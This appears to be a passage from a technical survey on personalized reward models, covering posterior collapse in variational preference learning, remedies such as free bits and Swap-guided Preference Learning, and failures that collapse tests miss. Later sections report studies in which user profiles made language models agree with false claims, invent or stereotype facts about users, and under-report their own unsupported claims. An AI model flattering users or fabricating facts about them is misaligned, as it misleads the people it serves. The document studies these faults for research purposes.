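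Kim and Kim list a cyclical schedule for the KL weight $\beta$ in their settings, but even their longest runs ended before $\beta$ completed a cycle. The settings don't specify whether the VPL baseline also used the schedule. This probably matters little, because their largest $\beta$ was too small for the KL penalty to explain the collapse.

Free bits, from Kingma and colleagues in 2016, replaces the KL term with

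$$\sum_j \max(a,\ \mathrm{KL}_j).$$

Free bits gives each latent dimension an allowance $a$. When a dimension's KL divergence from the prior is below $a$, the penalty is constant, so nothing pulls the encoder closer to the prior. Another version applies one allowance to the KL divergence summed over all dimensions. On Yelp reviews, free bits kept all 32 latent units active, but raising the allowance from 4 to 5 nats lowered the information in the latent from 1.9 to 1.3 nats.

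The allowance for a reward model should be small, because identifying one of four equally common user types takes only $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ nats. An allowance of 0.1 nats for each of VPL's 1,024 dimensions would total 102 nats, and the encoder could use nearly all of that to record which texts the user happened to compare.

A guaranteed minimum is stricter. In 2019 Razavi and colleagues restricted the encoder's outputs so that every dimension has a KL of at least $\delta$. From the formula for the KL term, this requires

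$$\mu_j^2 \ge 2\delta + 1 + \ln\sigma_j^2 - \sigma_j^2.$$

With $\sigma_j = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the mean must be at least 0.45 from zero. But an encoder can meet this requirement by returning 0.45 for every input, and something like this happened in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The KL in the table was exactly the minimum for 32 dimensions, $32 \times 0.1 = 3.2$ nats, and the latent held no information.

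Batch normalization closes this loophole by forcing the means to differ between inputs. For a reward model, the adjusted mean would be

$$\hat\mu_j(D_u) = \gamma\,\frac{\mu_j(D_u) - m_j}{s_j} + b_j,$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the average and standard deviation of the means over the users in a training batch. The designer fixes $\gamma$, and training adjusts $b_j$. The means then have a variance of $\gamma^2$ across the batch, and the average KL is at least $\tfrac12\sum_j(\gamma^2 + b_j^2)$. With $\gamma = 0.6$ and 32 dimensions, this is at least 5.8 nats, close to the measured 6.2.

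This remedy worked well on text and increased training time by only 4% on Yahoo. On Yelp, a classifier trained on the latents of 100 labeled reviews identified sentiment with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 66.1% when the latents came from an ordinary variational autoencoder. The latents therefore varied in a meaningful way, probably because nearly any information they contain about a text can help to reconstruct it.

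A user's latent only has to help predict choices, and most of what an encoder could record about a history doesn't help with that. Normalization would amplify useful and useless differences alike. If four users have raw means of 0.011, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.008, normalizing with $\gamma = 0.6$ and $b_j = 0$ spreads them to 0.38, −0.38, 0.76 and −0.76, even if the original differences came from the topics of the texts. Because normalization fixes each unit's variance at 0.36, every unit would count as active, and the active-unit test could no longer detect a problem.

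Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to their dialogue models. In these models, the encoder and the trained prior can collapse together, so they added a penalty for moving the prior away from a fixed Gaussian. The KL rose from 0.15 to 5.18 nats, and annotators rated the replies as more informative (1.54 against 1.39 on a three-point scale), but the replies overlapped less with the replies people had given.

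### Helping the encoder keep up

He and colleagues kept the encoder from lagging by updating it more often than the decoder, usually 30 to 100 times for each decoder update. With a limit of 10 encoder updates, the latent held 1.0 nats of information on Yelp, compared with 2.5 nats with a limit of 30. Training took 2.2 to 3.7 times as long as usual.

This procedure makes the latent informative while the decoder is still learning to predict, so the decoder can learn to use it through the ordinary objective. The same procedure could work in VPL, but only if it is used from the start of training. Once the scorer ignores the latent, the encoder gets no signal from prediction errors, and extra updates would only move the encoder toward the prior faster. Kim and Kim did not include this remedy in their comparison.

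Training the encoder before the decoder is another way to prevent the lag. When Zhu and colleagues trained with free bits, starting from an encoder that had already learned to compress texts, the information in the latent rose from 3.8 to 6.8 nats on the Yahoo dataset, and the loss fell from 331.0 to 326.2. For a reward model, learning to compress a user's history would mostly teach the encoder the history's topics, so predicting one of the user's choices from the others would be a better first task.

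Poddar and colleagues helped VPL's encoder in a different way, through context augmentation, which repeats each training comparison with different samples of the user's past choices. Suppose the history of a user who prefers cats contains many cat-against-dog pairs. The encoder receives a different sample of these pairs each time, while the scorer has to predict the same choice. An encoder that extracts the user's taste does well on every sample, because the taste stays the same when the texts change. The repetition also makes it harder to memorize which set of texts goes with which answer.

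Augmentation still doesn't require the scorer to use the latent, and a scorer that has memorized the comparison can ignore every sample. It does help if the encoder mainly lacks examples of how histories relate to choices. Kim and Kim don't say whether they repeated comparisons in this way. If they didn't, that may be one reason their VPL results were so much worse.

### Weakening the scorer

The most direct way to make the decoder use the latent is to make it worse at predicting without it. In 2017, Yang and colleagues replaced the usual text decoder with a less powerful one. The KL rose to 10 nats, but the model predicted texts less accurately than a language model with no latent. Chen and colleagues instead gave the decoder a degraded version of its input, so the missing details had to come through the latent.

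A reward model can't hide the responses from its scorer. If both responses are blank, no knowledge of the user's taste can reveal which one the user chose. The designer could hide only a shared score, in a model of the form

$$r(x,y,z) = s(x,y) + t(x,y,z),$$

by dropping $s$ at random during training. But $t$ also receives the responses, so it can learn the shared ranking itself and ignore $z$.

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* describes a version in which the latent can't be ignored. With one of its two language models, the method drops the shared scores half of the time. When they are dropped, the only remaining input is the latent's adjustment to the labels A and B, which doesn't depend on the responses' content, so the latent must predict the label. But in training, the encoder infers the latent from the same pair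 whose choice it has to predict, using the chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's. If this difference reveals which response came first, the latent can encode the label directly. The dropout then forces the model to use the latent without teaching it anything about the user's taste.

Selecting the training data is a safer substitute. If two types of user label the same pairs in opposite ways, the text alone predicts their choices no better than chance. Poddar and colleagues created this situation by keeping only disputed pairs. The scorer then needs the latent to predict choices better than chance, but training can still fail, as it did in two of Liu's three runs, even though a user-blind model did no better than chance on the same data.

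Dieng and colleagues changed the decoder in the opposite direction by connecting the latent directly to the decoder's later layers. This makes the latent easier for the decoder to use, but the decoder still doesn't need it. In the comparison by Menon and colleagues, this model had 7 active units but no measurable information in its latent.

### Rewarding information about the user

Other remedies add a term to the objective that rewards information in the latent. Menon and colleagues train a critic, a function that tries to match each latent to the input it came from. With users as the inputs, the added term would be

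$$c = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\log\frac{f(D_u, z_u)}{\sum_v f(D_v, z_u)}\right],$$

where $f$ is the critic's score for a match and $v$ runs over all users in the batch. The term is highest when every latent clearly belongs to one user's history, and maximizing it raises a lower bound on the information in the latent.

Three critics were tried: a self-critic that uses the encoder's own density, a neural critic that is a separate network, and a hybrid that shares its early layers with the encoder.

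| Model on Yahoo | KL | Information | Active units | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 328.9 |
| Extra encoder updates | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8 | 328.2 |
| Self-critic | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3 | 328.7 |
| Hybrid critic | 4.3 | 2.8 | 11 | 328.2 |
| Neural critic | 17.5 | 3.3 | 8 | 338.9 |

The hybrid critic's loss matched that of the model with extra encoder updates, and training took only 6% longer. The neural critic produced the most information but by far the worst predictions. On Omniglot images, however, it activated 28 units and slightly improved the loss.

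The critic's formula contains no decoder, so the critic could match every user perfectly while a scorer ignores the latent. The critic could also match users by topic, for example when one person asks about cooking and another about code. Adding a copy of each history with the choices reversed would make the task stricter, because the two histories would differ only in the choices.

### How Swap-guided Preference Learning works

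Kim and Kim's Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) also compares a user's history with its reversal. It extends VPL in three places: a loss on the encoder's output, a more flexible latent distribution, and a different way for the scorer to use the latent. Training goes through these steps:

1. The encoder processes the user's choices and returns a mean $\mu$, a log-variance $\ell$ and an extra vector $c$, the context.
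2. The encoder processes the same pairs with every choice reversed, as if a fictitious user had made them, and returns $\mu'$, $\ell'$ and $c'$.
3. The mirrored-user loss rewards opposite means and equal log-variances: $$L = \tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big).$$ The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones.
4. The system draws a latent $z_0$ from the Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and log-variance $\ell$.
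5. Two further networks transform $z_0$ into the final latent, using the contexts.
6. The scorer uses the final latent to rate both responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap into a predicted choice.

The total loss adds $L$, with a weight of 0.00001, to the usual prediction loss and KL term.

The mirrored-user loss makes the encoder sensitive to choices, but only weakly. It uses cosines, which ignore length, so means of 0.001 and −0.001 satisfy it about as well as means of 1 and −1. The loss also does not involve the scorer. An encoder could satisfy the first part of the loss by averaging the differences between chosen and rejected texts, because that average changes sign when the choices are reversed. Two users with the same taste but different texts would then get different latents.

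Step 5 is a normalizing flow, a sequence of reversible transformations that turns a simple distribution into a more complicated one. SPL first splits the context in two:

$$c_d = \tfrac12(c - c'), \qquad c_s = \tfrac12(c + c').$$

If one coordinate of the context is 3 for the real user and −1 for the reversed user, then $c_d = 2$ and $c_s = 1$. Reversing the choices changes the sign of $c_d$ and leaves $c_s$ alone. Each step of the flow then computes

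$$z_k = m_k(z_{k-1}, c_d) + s_k(z_{k-1}, c_s)\odot z_{k-1},$$

where $m_k$ shifts the latent, $s_k$ stretches it, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If the encoder ignores the choices, then $c = c'$ and $c_d$ is zero. So nothing can reach the shift through the context unless it depends on the user's choices, and a difference in topic alone cannot. An ordinary flow gives the whole context to both parts.

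The conditioning layer changes how the latent enters the scorer. VPL joins the latent to the response's embedding $e$. SPL uses it to adjust the embedding:

$$e' = g(z)\odot e + b(z).$$

If the rest of the scorer were linear, with weights $a_k$, the shift $b(z)$ would cancel in the difference between the two responses' scores, which would be $\sum_k a_k\,g_k(z)\,(e_{1,k} - e_{2,k})$. The scale $g(z)$ thus gives each user their own weights on the text features. This makes it easy for the model to represent personalized preferences, but training could still make $g$ the same for everyone. Kim and Kim say the layer also reduces the latent's influence when the model is uncertain about the user. The layer receives only the latent, not its variance, so it would have to infer the uncertainty from the latent.

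### Which parts of SPL matter

On the four-type data with the 8B model, SPL scored 62.21%, compared with 57.14% for VPL and 57.40% for a user-blind model. With the 3B model, the figures were 61.56%, 57.03% and 57.07%. At least 70% of SPL's units were active at every $\beta$ tested. SPL took less than 2% more training time than VPL. SPL's lead over the user-blind model shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2 when each user had only two to four past choices.

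Kim and Kim also removed parts of the 8B model:

| Mirrored-user loss | Split flow | Conditioning layer | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | 57.18% | 0% |
| – | Yes | – | 59.10% | 11% |
| – | – | Yes | 56.95% | 0% |
| Yes | – | Yes | 56.87% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | – | 62.14% | 94% |
| – | Yes | Yes | 62.08% | 93% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 62.21% | 96% |

No version without the flow had any active units or beat the user-blind model. Adding either the mirrored-user loss or the conditioning layer to the flow raised accuracy by about 3 points, but adding the other as well raised it by only about 0.1 more. The mirrored-user loss, which gives the method its name, added 0.13 points once the other two parts were in place, less than the variation between random seeds in many of the paper's other results.

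The loss mattered more in the 3B model. Removing it lowered accuracy from 61.56% to 58.53% but barely changed the share of active units, which fell from 82% to 79%. Using the loss alone left accuracy only half a point above that of the user-blind model. At a tenth of the usual weight, accuracy was still 59.74%. These effects are surprisingly large for a term that can change the total loss by only about 0.00001. One reason may be that AdamW rescales gradients.

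Splitting the context helps more consistently. Replacing the split flow with an ordinary one lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for the 3B model and 1.7 points for the 8B model.

The mirrored-user loss has only a weak effect on its own. Kim and Kim attribute this to the Gaussian latent, whose single peak can't represent complex preferences. That explanation is doubtful for this data, because every simulated user has one type. A single peak per user is enough, and the peaks of different users can still form four clusters. The flow may help mainly because it gives the user's choices a second, more direct path into the latent.

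### Are opposite choices opposite tastes?

SPL assumes that a user who makes the opposite choices should have the opposite latent. As with the reversal test, this assumption is reasonable for pairs that users disagree on but not for pairs on which everyone agrees.

The mathematics has the same problem. Kim and Kim want the latent $-z$ to reverse the predictions for $z$. If $\Delta(z)$ is the reward gap between two responses, this means $\Delta(-z) = -\Delta(z)$, so $\Delta(0) = 0$. For a user with a latent of zero, about whom the model has no information, it would then predict no preference between a working program and a broken one, so the latent would have to encode even the preferences that all users share.

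The training objective doesn't enforce this on the scorer, which never has to predict the reversed users' choices. The scorer can keep a shared preference $s$ and use the latent for the rest, so that $\Delta(z) = s + t(z)$. In that case, the paper's theoretical argument establishes little. Kim and Kim prove an upper bound on how far the predictions are from exact mirroring, and show that it is at least as tight for the split flow as for an ordinary one. One term of the bound is $\tfrac14|\Delta(z) + \Delta(-z)|$, which equals $\tfrac12|s|$ if $t(-z) = -t(z)$. For a strong shared preference of $s = 3$, the bound is at least 1.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A tighter upper bound also wouldn't prove that the actual error is smaller.

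The experiments suggest that SPL can help even if its assumption that users have opposites is false. SPL gained more on the data with four simulated types, none of which is the opposite of another, than on the two-type data. Reversed histories may help simply because they teach the encoder to respond to choices. Reversing only the pairs that users disagree on would keep that benefit without adding artificial users who prefer broken code.

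### Using other users as the prior

In federated training, each user's device trains on its own data and sends model updates to a server, so the choices themselves stay private. A device may hold very few choices. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* addresses this by replacing the standard Gaussian prior with a mixture of other users' latent distributions:

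$$p_i(z) = \sum_j w_j\,q_j(z).$$

Each device learns which other users to weight most. The Gumbel-Softmax in the title uses smooth weights, which training can adjust, to approximate a choice from a list. The latent remains continuous, so only the selection of other users is approximately discrete.

This prior no longer pulls everyone toward zero, but it still allows collapse. If all users have the same distribution, the mixture equals that distribution and every KL term is zero. The method therefore adds another loss, which each device uses to pull its latents toward a target vector. To assign the targets, the server divides the users' average latents into equally large clusters, one for each expected preference type, and gives each cluster a trainable target vector.

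This separates latents whether or not the clusters correspond to tastes. In one test, eight of ten users had helpfulness data and two had harmlessness data. If the two clusters are the same size, at least three helpfulness users must share a target with the harmlessness users. Yet the results, 68.3% for helpfulness and 87.2% for harmlessness, were close to those for an even split of users (66.5% and 89.2%), so correct assignments may not have mattered much.

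These percentages are the share of prompts for which a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained language model's response to an untrained model's. They don't directly measure the reward model. Each evaluation used at most 30 prompts, so a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 9 points. The judge was also told to choose the response that is "more helpful and harmless", whichever type of user the model was serving.

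The VPL baseline casts further doubt on win rates as a test of collapse. In the paper's plots, its latents form a single mixed cloud, which the paper interprets as posterior collapse. But with 10 users and the smaller language model, VPL won 62% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 48% to 49% for the two user-blind methods. Either the latent still carried useful information, or the gain came from something other than personalization.

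### Variational reward factorization

Lee and colleagues combine a variational encoder with weights on shared rewards. Their encoder turns each past choice $i$ into a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, then combines them so that more certain choices count more:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Combining two choices with means of 1 and −1 and variances of 0.1 and 0.4 gives a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.08. Each of the $K$ reference distributions has its own shared reward $\phi_k$, and those nearest the combined distribution get the largest weights.

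The prior is an equal mixture of the $K$ references. If the references are far apart, a user placed exactly at any one of them has a KL of about $\ln K$, or 2.1 nats for $K = 8$. The KL term therefore no longer penalizes the encoder for placing users at different references. But placing every user at the same reference gives the same KL, so a KL of 2 nats in this model is not evidence against collapse.

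A separation loss pushes the references apart when they are closer than a set distance. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on both PRISM and the most diverse version of Personal-LLM. But the loss acts on the references' positions in the latent space, not on their rewards. Eight well-separated references could therefore still have identical $\phi_k$, which is the same weakness as in LoRe.

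The prediction loss also allows for uncertainty. Let $\Delta_k$ be the gap between the two responses under $\phi_k$, with weighted mean $m$ and weighted variance $v$. The predicted probability is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

For a user with equal weights on two rewards whose gaps are 3 and −1, the mean is 1 and the variance is 4, so the probability is 65%. If both gaps were 1, it would be 73%. When the mean prediction is right, training can raise the probability by shifting the user's weight toward one reward or by making the two rewards agree, though making them agree is a step toward collapse. Replacing this variance-aware loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.6 points.

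The simulated data are good evidence that the full method personalizes. As the users in Personal-LLM became more diverse, the method's lead over a user-blind model grew from 1.9 to 4.0 to 4.9 points. VPL scored 0.9 to 3.8 points below the user-blind model in every setting.

On real people's choices, the lead was 1.7 points on PRISM and about 2 on TL;DR. Some of this may come from a better ranking shared across users. On new PRISM users, the method's advantage over the next-best personalized method was largest, at 1.9 points, when it received only one past choice. One choice is weak evidence of a person's taste, so replacing it with another person's choice would be an informative control.

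### Separating shared taste from personal taste

Reward Basis Decomposition, Eldagla and colleagues' model, handles shared taste more explicitly than SPL because it keeps population weights separate from personal ones. Suppose that in some direction the population weight is 3 and a user's personal weight is 0.8, for a total of 3.8. Reversing all of the user's choices is an extreme change because the total would become −3.8 while the population weight stayed at 3, which requires a personal weight of −6.8, far from that of any real person.

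This design doesn't prevent the personal weights from becoming useless, as they were on Community Alignment, but it makes the failure easy to measure.

The four recent papers tested for collapse in very different ways:

| Paper | Tests |
|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Active units, reversed choices (on VPL), own latent against random noise, plots, accuracy against user-blind models |
| *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* | Plots, win rates against user-blind methods, new users |
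| Lee and colleagues | Accuracy against a user-blind model, spread of users over the references, calibration of the predicted probabilities |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Removal of the personal weights, another user's reward direction, planted signals |

None of the three variational papers reports what happens when the model receives another real user's choices. This control needs no retraining for SPL and variational reward factorization, because the encoder can process the other user's history in a single pass.

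## Failures that a collapse test does not show

A reward model can pass a wrong-user control and still fail some or even all of its users. The control doesn't show how many users benefit or whether the model reacts to facts about them that should matter.

### Collapse for some users

In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) gave each user a separate reward model. For each request, a language model generated up to 30 answers and the user's reward model picked the best one (best-of-N selection). The tasks included writing headlines and product reviews, for the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories. No user had rated the answers, so Zhang and He scored each answer by its word overlap with the text the user had written.

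For each user, Zhang and He computed the correlation between rewards and overlap scores. On product reviews, the personal reward models averaged 0.43, compared with 0.40 for a shared model trained on everyone's data. But the correlation was below 0.1, which they count as collapse, for five of the 20 users under the personal models and for none under the shared model. The collapsed users averaged about −0.03, so the other 15 must have averaged about 0.58. The small rise in the average therefore combines a large gain for 15 users with an almost complete loss of correlation for five.

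A wrong-user control can hide the same split. If replacing the user's data lowers accuracy by 20 points for 15 users and not at all for the other five, the average drop is 15 points, which looks like successful personalization.

Collapse in this sense differs from making the same predictions for every user. In the one collapsed case that Zhang and He plot, the reward was nearly constant, so it couldn't rank that user's answers. Swapping in another user's reward model would change the rankings, and someone counting flipped predictions would conclude that the model was using the user's data. A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that the output is constant, because rewards that vary widely but are wrong can produce the same correlation.

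Zhang and He also computed the correlation separately for each request. On scholarly titles, it was negative for 46% of requests under the shared model and 37% under the personal models, which means that for those requests the reward model tended to score worse titles higher. A correlation over all of a user's requests can be high because the reward model has learned which requests get high scores whatever the answer, which doesn't help it choose between answers to the same request. In a test on headlines, a reward model with an overall correlation of 0.79 improved on random selection by only 8%.

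They blame partial collapse for the fact that personal models chose worse product reviews than the shared model did. Their own formula makes this doubtful. It predicts an average score of

$$\mu_u + \rho_u\,\sigma_u\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

for user $u$, where $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of that user's answers, $\rho_u$ is the correlation and $c$ is a constant. If $\sigma_u$ is about the same for everyone, only the average correlation matters, and that was higher for the personal models. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the requests with negative correlations. With two other ways of prompting the language model, the personal reward models did better than the shared one on product reviews.

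The collapsed users in the headline task had overlap scores that varied less than other people's. If all of a user's answers score close to 0.02, a reward model that always predicts 0.02 has almost no squared error left to reduce. Zhang and He's remedy is to predict a variance $s^2$ along with the score $m$, and to minimize

$$\tfrac12\ln s^2 + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2},$$

where $y$ is the true score. Averaged over five tasks, this cut the share of collapsed users from 15% to zero and the share of requests with a negative correlation from 25% to 6%. They explain that a large predicted variance weakens the training signal for users who are hard to predict. But when a user's scores barely vary, the errors are small, so the best variance is small too, and dividing by it strengthens the signal. The remedy may work for these users by magnifying small differences.

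Even when a model has not collapsed, a good average can hide weaker results for users with minority preferences. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, a reward model with identity vectors had the best average accuracy on Personal-LLM, but it only partly learned the preferences of the user who agreed with the majority vote 33% of the time. A separate reward model for that user learned those preferences well.

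Reporting results for each user, especially accuracy on disputed pairs, would reveal these failures. This requires enough data per user, because accuracy on 20 pairs has a standard error of about 11 points, and the model will look collapsed for some users by chance.

### Sorting users into types

A model can also distinguish a few types of user and miss the differences within each type. In this invented example, four users differ in the length and tone they want, but the model has learned only about length:

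| User | Wants | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, formal | Short, formal |
| 2 | Short, casual | Short, formal |
| 3 | Long, formal | Long, formal |
| 4 | Long, casual | Long, formal |

If half of the test pairs differ in length and half in tone, the model is right on 100% of the length pairs and 50% of the tone pairs, or 75% overall, while a user-blind model is right on 50% overall. When each user's data is replaced with that of a random other user, two of the three possible replacements prefer the opposite length, so accuracy on length falls to 33%. Accuracy on tone stays at 50%, and overall accuracy falls to 42%. The drop from 75% to 42% is evidence of personalization, but it does not show whether the model personalizes on tone.

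Swapping users 1 and 2 exposes the problem because no prediction changes, even though the two disagree on every pair that differs in tone. With real people, a developer can group users for whom the model makes nearly the same predictions and check whether their actual choices are equally similar.

Much of the simulated data in this field can't show whether a model has learned individual tastes or only sorts people into types. In Kim and Kim's data, for example, everyone of one type has the same taste, so a model that only sorts people could score perfectly.

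### Reacting to the wrong facts

Some answers shouldn't depend on the user. If someone states a false claim, a good assistant corrects it whoever they are. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often language models fail to challenge a claim that needs correction, which they call inappropriate agreement. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each tailored to one of 953 synthetic users, and varied the text that came before the message:

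| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 points |
| A very different user's profile | +0.3 points |
| The user's past conversations | +1.7 points |
| A very different user's past conversations | +2.2 points |
| Math, science and coding questions | −1.5 points |

The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points, while another user's profile had no statistically significant effect (95% interval from −0.1 to 0.8). In a wrong-user control, this would look like successful personalization, because only the right profile changes the answers. Past conversations also made the models more agreeable, but the same control would show no benefit from using the right user's conversations.

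The contrast between the two profiles probably has more than one cause. The replacement came from someone chosen to differ in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity, while the message was written to suit the original user. The wrong profile therefore fits neither the person nor the message. A similar user's profile would help separate these two causes.

These experiments tested models that write answers, but a reward model could have the same fault. To find it, a developer can pair responses that correct a false claim, which should score higher for every user, with responses that endorse it, then compare the reward gap with and without the profile.

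Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found more such side effects in 13 language models. They gave the models a profile, retrieved memories of past conversations, both or neither. On average, user data worsened the scores for irrelevant personal references by 45.9%, for narrowed options by 41.7% and for excessive agreement by 61.7%. To measure narrowing, they collected about 20 suggestions per question, marked the ones useful to each user, and computed what share of those the model mentioned. Replacing the user would show that the suggestions change, but not how many useful ones the model left out.

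The facts about the user may also be false. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model then labeled 143,616 claims about these people:

- *Grounded* claims restate one of the three facts.
- *Reasonable* claims go one common-sense step further.
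- *Stereotype* claims rest on what people of that kind are supposedly like.
- *Fabricated* claims have no support.

The last two kinds made up 35% to 49% of each model's claims. A human annotator who labeled 400 of the claims agreed with the model 95% of the time on whether a claim went too far. Some tasks almost require invention, such as describing someone's apartment from their job and hobbies, but the rate was at least 27% on every task and as high as 59%.

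When a reward model uses profiles written by a language model, its predictions can rest on invented facts and still pass every test for collapse, because invented facts differ between users just as true ones do. A developer can label each statement in a profile by the evidence for it in the user's history, delete the unsupported ones, and see which predictions change. Relying on the model that wrote the profile to report its unsupported claims can greatly underestimate them. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate of unsupported claims, at 48.7%, but its self-reported rate was 13.0%.

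### When user data lowers accuracy

True and relevant information can still make a reward model worse. *Personalized RewardBench* contains 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what the user wanted from the answer. For each question, a language model wrote one response that satisfies the list and one that avoids it. Gemini 3 Flash, the best reward model without user data, picked the satisfying response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, and 98% to 99% of the time when given the true list.

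The profile consists of ten of the user's past questions, with the user's explanations. Adding it directly to the input made standard reward models less accurate, so the benchmark's creators trained a planner, a language model that turns the question and profile into a list of what the user probably wants. When the reward models received this list instead of the raw profile, their accuracy recovered and was often higher than without any user data.

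The recovery suggests that the raw profile's format was a large part of the problem. But the planner trained on more than 24,000 questions with their true lists, so it may have learned what most people want from an answer to such a question rather than anything about individuals. Running the planner with another user's profile would test this.

The other remedy was to fine-tune reward models with a written persona as part of the input. Accuracy, averaged over the three topics, changed as follows:

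| Method | 3B model, without persona | 3B, with | 8B model, without persona | 8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| Group preference optimization | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL (weights on prototype preferences) | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

The persona helped most methods with the 8B model, but the best result in the table comes from a 3B model without it. Adding a profile therefore doesn't reliably improve a fine-tuned model's predictions. The comparison is imperfect because the Bradley–Terry version without the persona still received some other information about the user.

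The benchmark also can't isolate personal taste. Each question has only one user, so the data don't show whether other people would have preferred the rejected response. Human raters gave the rejected responses lower marks for general helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones), which helps explain why models do well without user data.

Learning a user's taste can also damage a reward model's other abilities. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model on individual users' choices. On P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, the model predicted those choices much better, but its scores on tests of safety and reasoning fell, in the worst case by about 20%. On TL;DR, where users disagree less, neither changed much. A developer can catch this damage by testing the personalized model on pairs where the right answer is the same for everyone.

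### From reward model to policy

A language model trained on a reward model's scores, called the policy, may not adapt to users even if the reward model predicts every user's choices correctly. If the policy receives no information about the user, it treats everyone alike, and training pushes it toward the answers with the highest average reward across users.

A policy that does receive user input can still give everyone the same answer. If $\kappa$ is the weight of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best policy $\pi_u$ for user $u$ satisfies

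$$\ln\frac{\pi_u(y_1)}{\pi_u(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r_u(y_1)-r_u(y_2)}{\kappa}.$$

Suppose the starting model writes a casual answer 1,000 times as often as a formal one, and a user's reward is 0.8 higher for the formal answer. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the right side is $-6.9 + 4 = -2.9$, so this user gets the formal answer only 5% of the time. A user who prefers casual answers almost never gets the formal one. The reward model ranks the answers correctly for both users, but both nearly always get the casual answer.

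Best-of-N selection has a similar limit. If 1% of the policy's answers are in the style a user wants, 16 sampled answers will include at least one in that style only 15% of the time.

In Li and colleagues' recommender, described at the start, differences between users shrank at a stage after the reward model. For ordinary reward models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the quality of the resulting policy, and that models with similar accuracy could lead to different policies.

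*Personalized RewardBench* tested this link with six reward models. Each selected the best of 16 answers from a small language model and, separately, trained that model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. A judge model scored the results against each user's list. Without a reward model, the average score was 0.136.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Score, best of 16 | Score after PPO |
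|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

In both selection and PPO, the most accurate reward model gave the best results, but the least accurate one came second. The rank correlation between accuracy and score was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for PPO. Neither is statistically significant, since with only six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89. The paper nevertheless calls the relationship strong, and both figures are higher than those for two older personalized test sets. Two of the PPO policies did worse than the untrained one, which may be because PPO ran without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

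None of these six reward models received user data, so the experiment can't show whether a reward that varies between users leads to a policy that also varies between users. It does show how well accuracy predicts answers that suit users.

The training algorithm may also favor some users over others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and the rest less likely. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that this favors the majority when groups of users have different typical rewards.

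The argument depends on which answers share an average. Suppose a majority user's answers have rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and a minority user's have 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If all eight are compared with their shared average of 0.55, training discourages even the minority user's best answer and encourages even the majority user's worst. If each user's answers are compared with that user's own average, the differences are the same for both users, so neither is at a disadvantage. In the paper's formula for standard GRPO, all the answers in a group are for the same user and prompt, so the bias the paper describes shouldn't arise in this way.

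The alternative method uses the past average and standard deviation for each type of user. It raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8% on a task of picking a user's next movie from four candidates. The gain may come from how the method weights different prompts, and average accuracy can't show whether minority users benefited.

The effects of small faults in a reward can grow during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a language model with GRPO, using a judge model's scores as the reward. The judge's instructions either emphasized a value such as supportiveness or played it down. Emphasizing the value rather than playing it down raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points after 10 training steps and by 3.0 points after 1,000. These results are for 20 values selected because they seemed likely to reward agreement, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The rewards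 weren't personalized, but a reward model that favors agreement more when it has a user's profile could have a similar effect.

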